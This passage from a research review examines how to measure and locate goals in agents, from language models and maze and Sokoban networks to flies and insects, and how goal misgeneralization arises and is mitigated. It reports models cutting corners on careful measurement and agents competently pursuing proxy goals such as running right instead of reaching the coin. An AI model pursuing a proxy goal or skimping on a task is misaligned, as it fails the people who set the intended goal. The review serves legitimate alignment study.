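R is the agent's average result, R0 is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result the agent's abilities allow. For the vehicle, R is 0.9 and R0 is 0.5. If its sensors identify the brighter side only 90 percent of the time, R* is also 0.9 and GD is 1. If the sensors are perfect, R* is 1 and GD is 0.8, but MEG is 0.37 in both cases.

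Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole. In both cases the formula divides zero by zero, so it gives no score instead of a misleading one.

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied the measure to eight language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all since replaced by newer models. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate how tall a tower it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the tower task.

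All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on the tasks that required measuring. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness metric captures something stable. A prompt to "really go for it" helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

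A low score can also come from a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring carefully. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a competing tendency in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that had to reach a marked square in a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Since 97 percent of its moves were still optimal, a score for reaching the square would hardly have changed. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioral tests need support from evidence inside the model.

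The measure is also hard to apply to robots like Herbert. You can ask a language model just to estimate the height of a block, but you can't ask Herbert just to find cans. An engineer could work out R* by testing its scanner and hand separately, but that would mean taking the robot apart.

### Measuring coordination in a group

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a guessing game to test whether a group of agents producing a result together does anything beyond what its members do separately. Ten language-model agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the agents must behave differently from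 one another.

One of Riedl's tests uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − [I(X_1,t; V_t+1) + … + I(X_n,t; V_t+1)]

V_t is the group's error in round t, X_k,t is agent k's guess in that round, and n is the number of agents. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do when we take each guess separately and add up the results. A second test looks for synergy between two agents, which is information they provide only together. For example, when two switches control one hallway light, you can tell whether the light is on only from the positions of both. Riedl compared the results with those from records he had scrambled by swapping the agents' guesses or shifting them in time.

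The experiment used 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the rules. In the second, they also got a personality, and in the third, they got both a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual 5 percent threshold on the first test, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups, and it was strong in all three conditions.

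Synergy alone did not mean that a group was working toward the target. Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. With the rules alone or with personalities, the guesses predicted essentially nothing. With the added instruction, they did predict the error, but no better than the guesses of the best two of the three agents. Groups did better when they had both synergy and overlapping information, but neither predicted success by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this result to argue for such tests whenever someone claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. But the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target, and Riedl used only one game.

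The observer chooses V, much as they choose a utility function for MEG. Riedl used the distance from the target because he knew the aim of the game. An investigator who knew nothing about the agents on OpenAI's unauthorized message board would first have had to guess what they were trying to achieve.

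## Can looking inside an agent show where its goal is?

A planner and a light-seeking vehicle that make the same choices get the same behavioral score, although only the planner stores a goal. Someone has to look inside to tell them apart. Shakey's programmers could read its goal formula. But nobody wrote out the workings of a fly's brain or a trained neural network, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what each part does.

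### Lesions, probes and interventions

These experiments produce three kinds of evidence. The last column gives the result each would have on Braitenberg's vehicle with crossed wires.

| Evidence | Method | What a positive result shows | In the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Remove or silence a part | The behavior depends on that part, at least in the conditions tested | With one wire cut, the vehicle drives in circles |
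| Probe | Train a small classifier to read some fact from internal activity | The activity contains information about that fact | The difference between the two signals gives the lamp's direction |
| Intervention | Change the activity to what it would be if the fact were different | Other parts use the activity as if it stood for that fact | Extra current from the left sensor turns the vehicle toward a lamp that isn't there |

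All three experiments would succeed on the vehicle, which has no goal representation, so success in any of them doesn't prove that an agent has one. An intervention comes closest to meeting the test for locating a goal, because it can redirect an agent while leaving its skills intact. But an intervention can also redirect an agent without changing its goal. The extra current changes where the lamp seems to be, and the vehicle still seeks light.

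### A transistor for Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation that reproduced the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors.

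Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing the transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In some of the other cases, it stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and one game may need an operation while starting up that the others don't. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because it could be taken to show that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

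The program in the machine's memory determines which game it plays. If someone swaps the program, the same transistors run Pitfall, so no lesion to the chip could have located what makes it play Donkey Kong. Lesioning Herbert could easily mislead us in the same way. Without the module that starts the arm when the wheels are still, Herbert would never pick up a can from a desk, but that module is no more specific to cans than an adding circuit is to Donkey Kong.

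Recordings of the chip's activity were misleading too. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five examples Jonas and Kording present had no direct connection to pixel brightness. They think the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. A probe can pick up coincidences of this kind. Jonas and Kording recommend testing such methods on artificial systems that people already understand before trusting them on a brain.

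### Eleven channels that track a piece of cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a neural network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

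A formula based on three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after accounting for path length, although the network sees the whole maze at once.

The network processes its picture of the maze in layers. Each layer consists of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that correspond to places in the picture. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid. By looking at them, Mini and colleagues picked out 11 that were most active wherever the cheese was.

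Across 200 mazes, copying these channels' activations from one maze into a run on another changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The 11 percent suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. The 40 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often moving the real cheese would change the preferred move, since it wouldn't do so every time either.

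In another experiment, they changed just one of the 32,768 activations, setting it to a high value at a chosen spot. The network often went there, even past real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for the direct path to each square:

score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here p_i is the probability that the network takes step i of the path. The average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.65 means only about a 1 percent chance of taking every step without a detour, so these scores are not success rates. Moving the actual cheese gave higher scores than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. It was harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

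Mini and colleagues then tried to change how strongly the network pursued the cheese and the top-right corner. They subtracted its activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector." Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. If these vectors controlled the strength of a goal, adding and subtracting them should have had opposite effects. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network detected more than what it pursued.

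### Plans inside networks that push boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Two teams studied networks of the same design that learned to play by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game. The networks have a memory and do several rounds of computation before each move.

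In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations stored for that square. These probes did far better than similar ones that received the board itself, which suggests that they were decoding the network's plan rather than solving the puzzle themselves. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

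For the interventions, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route changed | Control | Box's route changed | Control |
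|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In every successful case, the boxes still ended up on the targets. The edits therefore located the agent's plan and left its goal alone.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read their network's plan without probes. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 of the 59 plan channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3 percent.

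Directly editing the channels for the agent's movement produced the intended move 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for edits based on earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also relied on channels that only happened to vary with the plan, just as the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness only happened to vary with it.

They also worked out how the network builds its plan:

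1. Connections from the picture mark the first steps of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Other connections extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

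The goal of putting boxes on targets affects this process mainly at the first step, because backward paths start at targets. If an engineer made the network detect another kind of square at that step, it would presumably push boxes to those squares instead, much as the vehicle with heat sensors would drive toward radiators.

The network also prefers short solutions, because training penalized each move slightly. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan channels don't record how long a path is. The connections extend paths at a limited speed, so a shorter path usually joins a box to a target before a longer one can. The preference is therefore an implicit goal, even though the network's plans are explicit. Once they understood this, the researchers could make the network take the longer of two paths.

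An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found a plan inside such a network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes paced in cycles while its plan grew longer and better. Someone watching only its moves would probably have thought it was wandering aimlessly.

### How a fly keeps its course

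A walking fly can hold a steady course at a seemingly arbitrary angle to the sun. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, recorded from flies that walked on a floating ball, with a bright bar in place of the sun. In each of two groups of neurons, EPG and FC2, a bump of activity shifts across the group as the fly's direction changes, somewhat like a compass needle.

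While a fly is on course, it faces the direction it is trying to go, so a probe could read both its heading and its goal from either the EPG bump or the FC2 bump. The researchers separated the two by suddenly moving the bar 90 degrees. They analyzed the trials in which the fly turned back to its old course, since its goal had presumably stayed the same. The EPG bump had moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump, on average, had not moved measurably. EPG neurons therefore signal the fly's heading, and FC2 neurons signal its goal.

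The team then used a laser to activate FC2 neurons at two places that should represent roughly opposite directions. The headings the flies took in response to the two activations differed by 166 degrees on average. The headings varied from fly to fly because each fly's compass has its own offset from the bar.

A third group, PFL3, receives both signals and steers the fly. Its combined output is approximately:

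turning signal = A × sin(goal angle − heading angle)

A sets the strength of the turn. The signal is zero when the fly is on course. This steering rule has a term for where the agent should be heading, which the rule for Braitenberg's vehicle lacks. Moving the FC2 bump changes that term and leaves the fly's ability to walk and steer intact, so the bump meets the test for locating a goal more clearly than anything in the maze network does.

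Silencing neurons would, on its own, have made the circuit look unimportant. When the researchers silenced about 10 of the 24 PFL3 neurons in flies that had to remember six wind directions, the flies held only about one direction fewer than normal flies. This matched the researchers' model, in which the remaining neurons can still steer the fly toward most goals.

Mussells Pires and colleagues caution that the FC2 activity "need not store the fly's goal." The bump sometimes drifted although the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged. The goal might be stored in the strength of the connections to these neurons, and FC2 would then pass it on.

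### A language model's blurry map

Arghal and colleagues looked for similar signals in GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they tested on reaching a marked square in a grid. The prompt draws the grid as text, with one symbol per cell. The model then writes out its reasoning and chooses one move. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt and again after the reasoning, and trained probes to predict from it whether each cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Combining the predictions for all the cells produced a map of the grid.

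On 11-by-11 grids, a probe that could only add up weighted activations labeled 39.1 percent of cells correctly, while a probe with an extra layer labeled 75.7 percent correctly. Depending on grid size, the second probe recognized between 83 and 99 percent of goal cells, but it also labeled several neighboring cells as the goal. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The decoded maps showed walls much less clearly. The model's activity thus contained a coarse map of where the agent and the goal were.

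After the reasoning, the map's overall accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, but the next move became easier to read. Another probe predicted it correctly 41.5 percent of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5 percent from activity after it. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to predict from the earlier activity, though the probe got all five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases (random guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the reasoning shifts the model from the general layout toward the immediate decision. The goal's position was harder to read just before the model acted on it, which is also a reason not to treat readability as a measure of how strongly a model has a goal.

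They also checked the model's moves against its own decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5 percent were optimal on it. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. They interpret this as evidence that many mistakes came from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The 57.9 percent figure may overstate how many mistakes the map explains, because in an open grid two of the four moves usually lead toward any given square, so many wrong moves would count as right even on an arbitrary map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

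The interventions were less successful. The team made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying every layer at once changed it only when done at the grid symbols or just before the answer. Copying at the grid symbols is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying just before the answer is close to overwriting its decision, so neither isolates a goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is probably spread across layers, and leave the causal link as an open problem.

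The model was also attracted to a useless key, which drew most of its wrong moves. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grid without a key. When a key opened a door that blocked the way, the model succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Their map probes had no category for keys, so the probes could not have revealed this attraction.

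### Knowing where the goal is and having the goal

Suppose someone trained a second maze network to *avoid* cheese. It would need to represent the cheese's position too, so it might well develop the same 11 channels, and a probe would read the position equally well in both networks. If a researcher then edited the channels to indicate cheese in the lower left, the first network would go there and the second would stay away. The networks would differ in how their later layers use the channels, just as Braitenberg's two vehicles differ in whether their wires cross.

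The same applies to GPT-OSS-20B. A model instructed to avoid the marked square would also need the square's position. Decoding the position therefore shows that the model has this information, but whether it has the goal of reaching the square depends on what it uses the information for.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to test whether an agent has mechanisms that store and stabilize a goal or only appears to have one. To test a language model, researchers could give it a grid with two marked squares and a prompt that specifies which one to reach. They would look for activity that changes with the instruction while the map stays the same, then edit only that activity. If the model went to the other square and still found its way around walls, they would have located its goal in the sense that matters here. The fly experiment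 came close to this, because moving the bar changed the fly's heading but left its goal unchanged.

### What a failed search can show

When a researcher finds no goal in an agent, the goal may be spread over many parts, the agent may have no part that represents it, or the tool may be too weak to find it. Further tests give different results in each case.

| Test | Goal spread over many parts | No part represents the goal | Tool too weak |
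|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one part | Little or no effect | May damage a skill, but doesn't cleanly redirect the agent | Little or no effect |
| Edit many parts together, with the same observations | Redirects the agent | Doesn't cleanly redirect the agent | Unclear |
| Use the same tool on a similar agent with a known stored goal | Finds the goal, if that one is also spread out | Finds the goal | Misses the goal |

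Editing one part of an agent at a time can fail to change a goal that is stored in several places. Suppose five units each store an agent's destination and the agent follows the majority. A probe can read the destination from any of them. Removing or editing one or two units doesn't change where the agent goes, but editing three does. The results for GPT-OSS-20B would fit this pattern, although they don't establish it. If the 456 runs were independent, 456 failures would mean that such an edit works less than about 0.7 percent of the time. But that estimate covers only the three layers and four sets of text positions that the team tried one at a time, not edits to, say, five layers together.

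Researchers can test whether a tool is too weak by trying it on a system they understand, as Jonas and Kording advise. They could train a network that is similar in size and design to the agent but receives its goal as a separate input, and check whether the tool finds where the network stores that goal. A weak tool can mislead researchers. Someone who had tried only the simpler of the two map probes, which was 39.1 percent accurate, might have reported that GPT-OSS-20B had no useful map.

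If researchers search an agent for a goal representation and find nothing, they still need to explain how it produces the behavior without one before they can conclude that none exists. Researchers studying the Sokoban network could explain its preference for short paths by the speed at which paths grow, and they used the explanation to override the preference. A missing goal representation is also more plausible in an agent with a single job, like Herbert, than in one that pursues different ends when it observes the same scene. If a search inside an agent with many ends finds nothing, the tool may have missed the goal, or the information may be outside the agent, like the mail robot's colored line.

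## What is goal misgeneralization when no goal is encoded?

The term "goal misgeneralization" suggests that an agent learned a goal, but the wrong one. Herbert and army ants also go wrong in new surroundings, but the term fits them less clearly.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that learned to earn a reward earns little in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different ..." The paper contrasts this with capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

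Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

The number of coins collected doesn't show this clearly, because an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

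Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in three other environments, including the cheese maze whose network Mini and colleagues later examined.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow diagonal line in a maze | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time |
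| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last environment, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

The goals "go to the right" and "go to the wall at the end" predict the same behavior in CoinRun, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go to the right."

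This result also shows that looking for a goal inside an agent can be misleading. The network had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of it. The critic is the closest thing in this network to a record of what is worth reaching, but someone who took it for the agent's goal would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall or come back to it.

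### Skill and goal in an agent with only a table of moves

In Braitenberg's vehicle, nobody can check the goal and the skill separately, because the same two wires provide both. The distinction between a wrong goal and a missing skill still applies to such agents. One example is the agent on a row of five places, whose table of moves kept bringing it back to place 3. Suppose its designer wanted it to go to a lamp, which stood at place 3 during training but is now at place 5. The agent still returns to place 3 from anywhere on the row and recovers from failed steps. A second agent has learned what to do only at places 1 and 2 and moves at random everywhere else, so it wanders if it starts at place 5. Neither agent stores a destination, but the first competently goes to the wrong place, while the second lacks the skill to navigate most of the row. They differ in how they respond to a new starting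 point or a failed step.

Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, using Orseau and colleagues' method for telling agents from devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and pursuing some goal explains the behavior better than following a fixed rule. A lower surprise means a better explanation. Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths they had generated in a 20-by-20 grid.

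| Behavior after the change | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 30 | 14.1 | 99.99% |
| Moves at random unless it meets its old route | 69 | 72 | 6.74% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 99.99% |

The calculation uses only the paths, so even the standard definition doesn't require an encoded goal. It does require a list of goals the agent might have. The list was easy to write for the grid because every square was a possible destination. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful list is generally hard to write, and that systems made of many agents don't fit naturally into their framework.

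### Cues that stop being reliable

Agents made of reflexes often fail in new surroundings because a cue no longer indicates the situation it used to.

| Agent | Cue | Regularity it relied on | Change that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert | Its wheels are still | The base stops when a can is within reach | It has to stop in a queue |
| Gull chick | A pointed object with a red spot | Such an object is a parent's bill | Somebody holds out another object like that |
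| Flying insect | The brightest part of its view | The sky is the brightest thing around | A lamp is brighter |
| Army ant | The scent trail of the ants ahead | The ants ahead are on their way somewhere | The trail closes into a loop |

In his thesis, Connell foresaw the first failure, in which Herbert gets stuck in a queue and extends its arm toward the next person. The gull chick makes a similar mistake when it begs from an object that has no food.

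Insects that gather at lamps show how easily observers can attribute the wrong goal. Older theories held that insects fly toward a lamp as they would toward a gap in the leaves, or that they mistake it for the moon and try to keep a steady course by it. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) tested these ideas with 477 field videos and with motion capture in a laboratory. Most of the insects flew at right angles to the light rather than toward it, with their backs tilted toward it. On a scale from −1 (back turned directly away from the light) to 1 (directly toward it), the four main species scored between 0.79 and 0.84. One of them, a dragonfly, scored 0.17 in the dark.

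For most of the history of insect flight, the reflex of turning their backs to the brightest area kept insects the right way up. Next to a lamp, this reflex makes them circle, climb until they stall, or flip over above the light and dive. Fabian and colleagues simulated insects with this reflex, and on average they got no farther from the lamp. Simulated insects without the reflex moved away at 1.85 meters per second.

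Two experiments help distinguish the theories. In the first, insects flew normally beneath a white sheet that an ultraviolet lamp lit from below, much like a bright sky, but they tumbled and crashed when the lit sheet was on the ground. In the second, the team switched between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect steering by the moon would keep the light on the same side of its body, but in 25 of the 37 videos in which the insect began to circle the second lamp, it reversed direction, which put the light on its other side.

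The reflex doesn't explain why oleander hawkmoths flew straight over the lamps in the laboratory, although lamps outdoors do trap them. Fabian and colleagues also do not know why insects don't tilt toward the moon. They didn't test how insects arrive from far away, but they cite an experiment in which only 2 of 50 moths released 85 meters from a light ended their flight at it, so lamps may mostly trap insects that were already flying past.

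Army ants are blind and follow the scent of the ants ahead of them. Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015) describes a circle of army ants, 365 meters around, that the naturalist William Beebe found in British Guiana. The column was six lines wide in many places, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, as they would on the way to a new home. Ants in such a circle march until they die of exhaustion, because each one follows the scent ahead as it always does and none can detect that the column is moving in a circle.

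### A policy that anyone can read

When a trained network fails, it's hard to see which cue it relied on. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question is about one square near the agent, such as whether there is lava directly ahead. Marton trained the tree directly, whereas other methods usually train a network first and then approximate it with a tree, so the tree people read may differ from the trained policy.

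The DistShift task is to cross a small room to a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to keep an empty space on its left, which made it follow the wall, and not to step into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava. Marton predicted from this that the agent had not learned the task, and when the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck.

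Marton then retrained the agent with the goal and lava in random places. Part of the new tree identifies the goal square and directs the agent into it, and the agent solves the randomized rooms. If an engineer made that part respond to another kind of square, the agent would presumably go there instead, so the part resembles Herbert's can finder. The first tree had no such part, even though both trees worked equally well in the original room.

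Marton calls the first tree's failure goal misgeneralization. That seems doubtful, because the agent did not competently go anywhere else. When Langosco and colleagues counted failures in CoinRun, they treated getting stuck as a lack of skill. The tree is still good evidence that one can see why a policy will fail by finding the regularity it depends on, whether or not any part of the policy encodes a goal.

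### Training on the levels where the proxy fails

Going right in CoinRun is a proxy goal, meaning that it leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to get coins anywhere.

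But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that a few such levels aren't always enough. Suppose a mouse can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from the usual corner in 1 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it could produce this mouse, though it won't necessarily.

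Their alternative uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible result in a level and the agent's own result:

regret = best possible return − agent's return

A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent learns on those. For the mouse that ignores the cheese, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, because regret there can be close to 1 instead of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole level and its worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable, then its average return is within 0.02 of the best possible for any mix of levels.

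They compared the two approaches in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels in which the proxy fails.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of such levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Usually more chests than keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the first environment, every regret-based method tested worked when 1 percent of levels came from the group in which the proxy fails. The best method made new levels by editing existing ones and calculated regret using the exact best possible return for each level. It worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 came from that group.

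In practice, the best possible return is rarely known. When the level-editing method used the agent's highest return so far instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests. Agents seldom got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could do. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual levels and that the adversary can find or make such levels.

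In the proofs, a policy is any rule that assigns actions to situations, so they apply equally to a network, a decision tree and the table for the row of five places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that an agent behaves "as if" it were pursuing the proxy goal. Their method doesn't require knowing whether the agent stores a goal, or even which proxy it might pick up, in advance.

### What agents carry over from earlier training

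Agents often go through several stages of training, each with its own goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the stages combine. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one such goal, and others had two, one after the other. They trained 108 agents this way and another 190 with distracting objects, for a total of 298.

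Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that had never been a goal in training, and tested each pair 100 times. Nothing in training determined what an agent should do with most of these pairs, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, they used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

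Goals from the first stage still affected agents' choices after the second stage, even when the second goal had a different color and shape. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Shape usually counted for more than color. Brown and Young describe this with a model in which training on one object also raises the value of similar ones. If all values start at zero:

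value of B after training on A = (1/τ) × similarity(A, B) / similarity(A, A)

The constant τ is the same for all agents, and Brown and Young fitted the similarities to the agents' choices. With these values, an agent trained on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63 percent of the red cross's value and a red ring about 25 percent, so shape matters more than color. Langosco and colleagues' agent favored color over shape when it chose the yellow gem over the red line, so which feature matters more seems to depend on the objects or the training.

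The full model has 57 fitted parameters, while each network has 4.8 million. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all outcomes are equally likely. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204. A version that used both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153.

These results come from one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They did not look for the scores inside the networks. The scores summarize choices, as Dennett's intentional stance would allow, and an agent could make consistent choices without storing any scores.

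### A definition that needs no encoded goal

These cases suggest a definition that applies to networks and reflexes alike. An agent misgeneralizes its goal in a new setting if:

1. its behavior there still tends toward some end, from varied starting points and despite disturbances; and
2. that end is not the intended one.

For animals, "intended" has to mean what natural selection favored. The end also can't be "doing what the agent does," because every agent achieves that, as Shah's utility function showed. The table applies the definition to the cases above and to the reliable can-collecting robot that takes home a candle.

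| Case | End that the behavior still serves | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Going to the right | Yes |
| Robot with the candle | Bringing home can-shaped objects | Yes |
| Herbert in the queue | None | No, one reflex goes off at the wrong time |
| Gull chick | Perhaps begging from objects with a red spot | Only if it keeps begging without being fed |
| Insect's tilt reflex | Keeping its back to the brightest area | Yes |
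| Insect's flight as a whole | None, or only weakly staying near the lamp | Probably not |
| Ant column | None | No |
| First decision tree | None that it reaches | Probably not |

The robot with the candle and Herbert in the queue show that one design can fail in both ways. The first robot would drive around a chair to get to the candle. Herbert extends its arm because its wheels have stopped, and nothing else it does helps it reach people.

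The first condition mentions disturbances because otherwise, as Barandiaran and Rama argued, any state an agent ended up in would count as its goal. One could test whether the ants' goal is to walk in a circle by moving them and seeing whether they come back. Presumably they would instead follow whatever trail they were on. A different test for the gull chick is whether it soon stops begging from an object that never feeds it. If it did, food would be a better candidate for its goal, and begging from the object would be a mistake that it could correct.

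The definition gives different results for the insect's reflex and for the flight it controls because the two are organized around different things. The insects tilt toward the light very consistently, but they stay near the lamp much less consistently. A gust of wind scattered circling insects, and in 33 of 70 videos they did not go to the second lamp when the first went out. So the reflex works competently, but toward the wrong end, and as a result the insect can no longer fly properly. Anyone applying the definition to an agent made of many parts therefore has to specify whether they mean a part or the whole.

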